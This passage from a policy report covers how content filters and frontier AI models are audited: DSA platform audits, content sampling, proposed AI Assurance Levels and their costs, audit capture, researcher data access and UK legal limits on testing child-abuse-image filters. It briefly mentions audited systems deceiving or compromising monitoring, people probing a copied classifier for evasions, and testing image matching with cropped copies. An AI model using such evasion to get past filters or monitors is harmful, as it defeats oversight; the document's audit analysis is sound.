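KPMG was also more open about what it couldn't establish. When assessing users' control over recommendations, it said it could not get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made during the year. It gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors because the Commission had already opened proceedings. The audit therefore provided no independent view of TikTok's protections for children, although the Commission's case had made the question more pressing.

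Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted limits, while the other platforms received positive ones on evidence no stronger. If that pattern is general, auditors benefit from keeping quiet about gaps, but four reports can't establish that it is. KPMG audited only TikTok, so the difference may come from KPMG's caution or from TikTok's record-keeping. The confidential versions of the reports may also contain tests the researchers never saw.

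A check of documents and screens can miss false explanations, as an experiment on TikTok showed. TikTok tells users why it recommended a video. According to research that Solarova and colleagues cite, it gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that TikTok displayed an explanation would not have discovered this, because it required testing with accounts whose history was known.

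Audits and outside tests can also reach different results without contradicting each other, because they may examine different things. EY's conclusion on minors was favourable to Instagram, but it concerned targeted adverts. Testers in 2025 gave a failing grade to 30 of the 47 teen protections they tried on Instagram, mostly covering messages, comments, recommended posts and time limits. A positive conclusion on one article of the Act is not evidence about protections that the article doesn't cover.

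### Sampling content instead of paperwork

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to simulate users and record how the platform responds, much as testers do with test accounts. In May 2025, Sekwenz and colleagues argued that auditors should instead sample actual content and have people judge each item against the law and the platform's terms.

The result depends on whether the auditor samples posts before or after moderation. Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 posts before moderation, finds that 100 break the rules, and then learns that the platform removed 70 of them. The platform's recall on this sample is 70%. The only violations in a sample drawn after moderation would be those the platform missed, so the auditor could not calculate recall from it. Such a sample does show what users are exposed to, and outsiders can often collect one themselves, but they need the platform's cooperation to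 sample posts before moderation.

Sekwenz and colleagues point out that the audit rules ask for attention to regional and linguistic differences, so the sample also has to cover them. A filter that works badly in one of the EU's smaller languages could still perform well on an EU-wide sample, because that language would contribute only a handful of posts. An auditor can catch this by sampling each language separately.

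The existing rules define a test broadly enough to include experiments and checks of algorithmic systems, so an auditor could already plant items in a live filter or sample its decisions. But the rules don't require either, and a platform that pays for its own audit has little reason to ask for the most demanding one.

### A proposal for auditing AI companies

Brundage and colleagues propose a system of audits for the developers of the most capable AI models. Their paper has more than 40 authors, who don't all endorse every claim in it. Several work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain business if companies adopted the proposal.

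The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of an audit know how much the auditor took on trust. The table lists the parts most relevant to a filter.

| Level | Duration | Relevant access | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions, with safety classifiers on or off | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
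| 2, moderate | Months | Ability to remove all safeguards; test logs; past incidents; staff interviews | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models; continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware attestation; unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

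The paper recommends level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 it described level 1 as achievable immediately and level 2 as likely to become practical by mid-year. It said levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

At level 1, an auditor could confirm that a filter exists and measure how many of their own test items it misses, but would still rely heavily on the company's word that users get the same configuration. At level 2, the auditor would check this by comparing statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models. Like other tests of a model's identity, that comparison could miss a change in a classifier that is separate from the model.

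Filters also change faster than auditors can write reports. Brundage and colleagues say that relaxing a filter's threshold or replacing a safety classifier can make an audit misleading. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. For a filter, those conditions could include the classifier's version and threshold. Any earlier finding about Anthropic's biology classifier for Fable 5 would then have expired when the company retrained it in August 2026, and a new test would have been due.

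### Cost, secrecy and who pays the auditor

The largest AI companies can easily afford a million-dollar audit, but a start-up may not. Brundage and colleagues reply that the level of assurance should depend on the risk, and that automation should bring costs down. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, cover far more than filters, including company governance and protecting models from theft. A narrow test of one filter can cost much less, as the Canadian audit's low API fees suggest.

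A more serious objection is that someone who obtained a copy of a classifier could search in private for messages that get past it. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises, using devices the company controls, or running their tests in an isolated computing environment.

The environment also has to hide the auditor's test items from the company, which could otherwise train its filter on them. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure hardware to protect both sides' material. So far the method has run only on small systems that no customer uses, so it is unclear whether it would work for a filter handling millions of messages.

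Even with good access and security, an auditor that hopes to keep a platform as a client has a reason to be lenient, whether or not this year's fee depends on the result. Researchers call this audit capture. Solarova and colleagues list three remedies that policymakers have largely overlooked: rotating audit firms, funding independent auditors publicly, and having auditors work adversarially. Rotation removes the hope of a long relationship, but each new firm has to learn the platform's systems. Public funding removes commercial pressure, although a government may have its own reasons to want a particular result.

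Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. From level 3 up, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. A supervisory body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US listed companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

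They also want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This would remove the incentive to stay silent about missing evidence. By that standard, KPMG was right to mark TikTok down where it couldn't get the evidence it needed, and EY should have explained its favourable conclusion about YouTube's age checks.

### Terms of service and researchers' access to data

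Testers who don't sign a contract with the provider still accept its terms of service when they open an account. These terms often forbid false identities, false ages and automated posting, and testing may require all three. The provider can close the account, as Twitch repeatedly did during the AutoMod audit, or threaten a lawsuit that could ruin a small research group even if it failed.

Brundage and colleagues call for "safe harbors", legal protections for people who test AI systems in good faith. They would limit the protection to testers who follow established good practice, since otherwise anyone caught attacking a filter could claim to be a researcher. Requiring testers to notify the provider in advance would defeat the purpose of a covert test. Testers could instead register their accounts confidentially with a regulator, which could vouch for them in a dispute.

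Article 40.12 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to provide publicly accessible data to qualifying researchers who study systemic risks. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes how AlgorithmWatch, the research and campaign group where he works, tried to use this provision. The group was building a system to detect posts and apps that promote "nudify" tools, which make sexual images of people without their consent.

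AlgorithmWatch applied to X in June 2025. X refused, saying the application did not show a connection to the systemic risks listed in the Act. This is surprising because gender-based violence is one of those risks. X had sent the same text to many other applicants, which suggests a standard refusal rather than a judgement on this project. The group complained in July and later wrote to individual employees, but received no answer.

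Other companies were more cooperative. Apple and Google made it fairly easy to get data from their app stores, where the group's early tests found few obvious nudify tools. Meta provided access through its own research tool, but Marsh says some of the rules for using it make it difficult to report content that breaks Meta's policies. A tester who accepts such rules may find content that a filter missed but be unable to publish those findings properly.

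Marsh is a party to this dispute, but the Commission's enforcement supports his complaint. At the end of 2025 it fined X €120 million for several violations, including a failure to give researchers access to public data. That failure made it harder for outsiders to find out whether X's filters are worse than anyone else's, and the fine itself is not evidence that they are.

Even if platforms fully complied with Article 40.12, researchers could not calculate recall or over-blocking, because public data leaves out the posts that the filter removed.

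### Filters for child sexual abuse imagery

Researchers can usually test a filter by writing a hateful sentence or staging a photograph, but they can't produce child sexual abuse imagery for a test, because making, possessing or sharing it is a serious crime. Uploading a known image to see whether a platform blocks it would mean possessing and distributing it. Asking an image generator for new material carries the same legal risk, because if the safeguards failed, the tester would have created an illegal image.

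UK law makes few exceptions to the ban on making indecent images of children. The section of the Protection of Children Act 1978 headed *Exception for criminal proceedings, investigations etc* protects people who need to make such an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, and covers the intelligence services. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, has a separate defence. None of these provisions was written for journalists or academics who want to measure a filter's miss rate.

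The ban has limited companies as well as outsiders. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that the law blocked companies from testing whether an AI system could produce this material, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they tried. As a result, developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked. Any company that claimed its safeguards were effective must have relied on indirect evidence.

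Parliament has created a way to permit some of this testing. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets a government minister make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution. A tester is protected only once Parliament has approved the regulations and the minister has authorised that tester. The regulations can set conditions and fees, and create fines for testers who break the rules.

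The power covers tests of whether a technology can create prohibited material, or whether someone built or adapted it to do so. Prohibited material includes child sexual abuse imagery, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The power therefore suits tests of image generators and their safeguards. The definition does not mention filters that detect illegal images when users upload them, so a researcher who tested one by uploading a known illegal image to a social platform would apparently remain unprotected.

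The Act also doesn't require testers to be independent of the company. The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, lists AI developers among the possible testers, along with charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove this material from the internet. A developer that tests its own model will learn something it could not lawfully find out before, but any result it publishes will still be a self-report. A charity's result would be outside evidence, provided the charity could choose its own tests and publish the outcome.

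Testing is also voluntary. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reported that the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the reform but wanted testing to be mandatory. When testing is voluntary, the companies with the weakest safeguards have the most reason to decline it.

The filters that the new power does not cover are becoming compulsory. Martin (2026) reported in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that Ofcom finalised rules in November requiring large platforms to detect child sexual abuse material in content that users share publicly. The rules cover new images as well as ones already in a database, and take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Ofcom will need a way to check that these filters work. Its legal defence extends to people who assist it with online safety, so testing filters on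 its behalf may be the clearest lawful route for outside experts.

Testers could check the part of the system that matches known images more safely if the organisation that keeps the database of fingerprints added entries for 50 harmless, unpublished photographs. They would then upload the photographs through ordinary accounts, along with cropped or bordered copies. If the filter missed the originals, either matching would not be running on that route or the platform's copy of the database would be out of date. If it missed only the altered copies, the platform would be vulnerable to a common form of evasion. The provider must not know which entries are harmless, but the police and reporting centres would have to know in advance, because a match can lead to a criminal report.

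Measuring how often a classifier misses new abuse images requires real examples, so only an organisation that may lawfully hold them could do it. The provider could supply its classifier for that organisation to run on secure premises, and the organisation could publish the error rates without releasing any images. The organisation would also need evidence, such as an attestation from secure hardware, that the platform uses the same classifier and threshold on live uploads.
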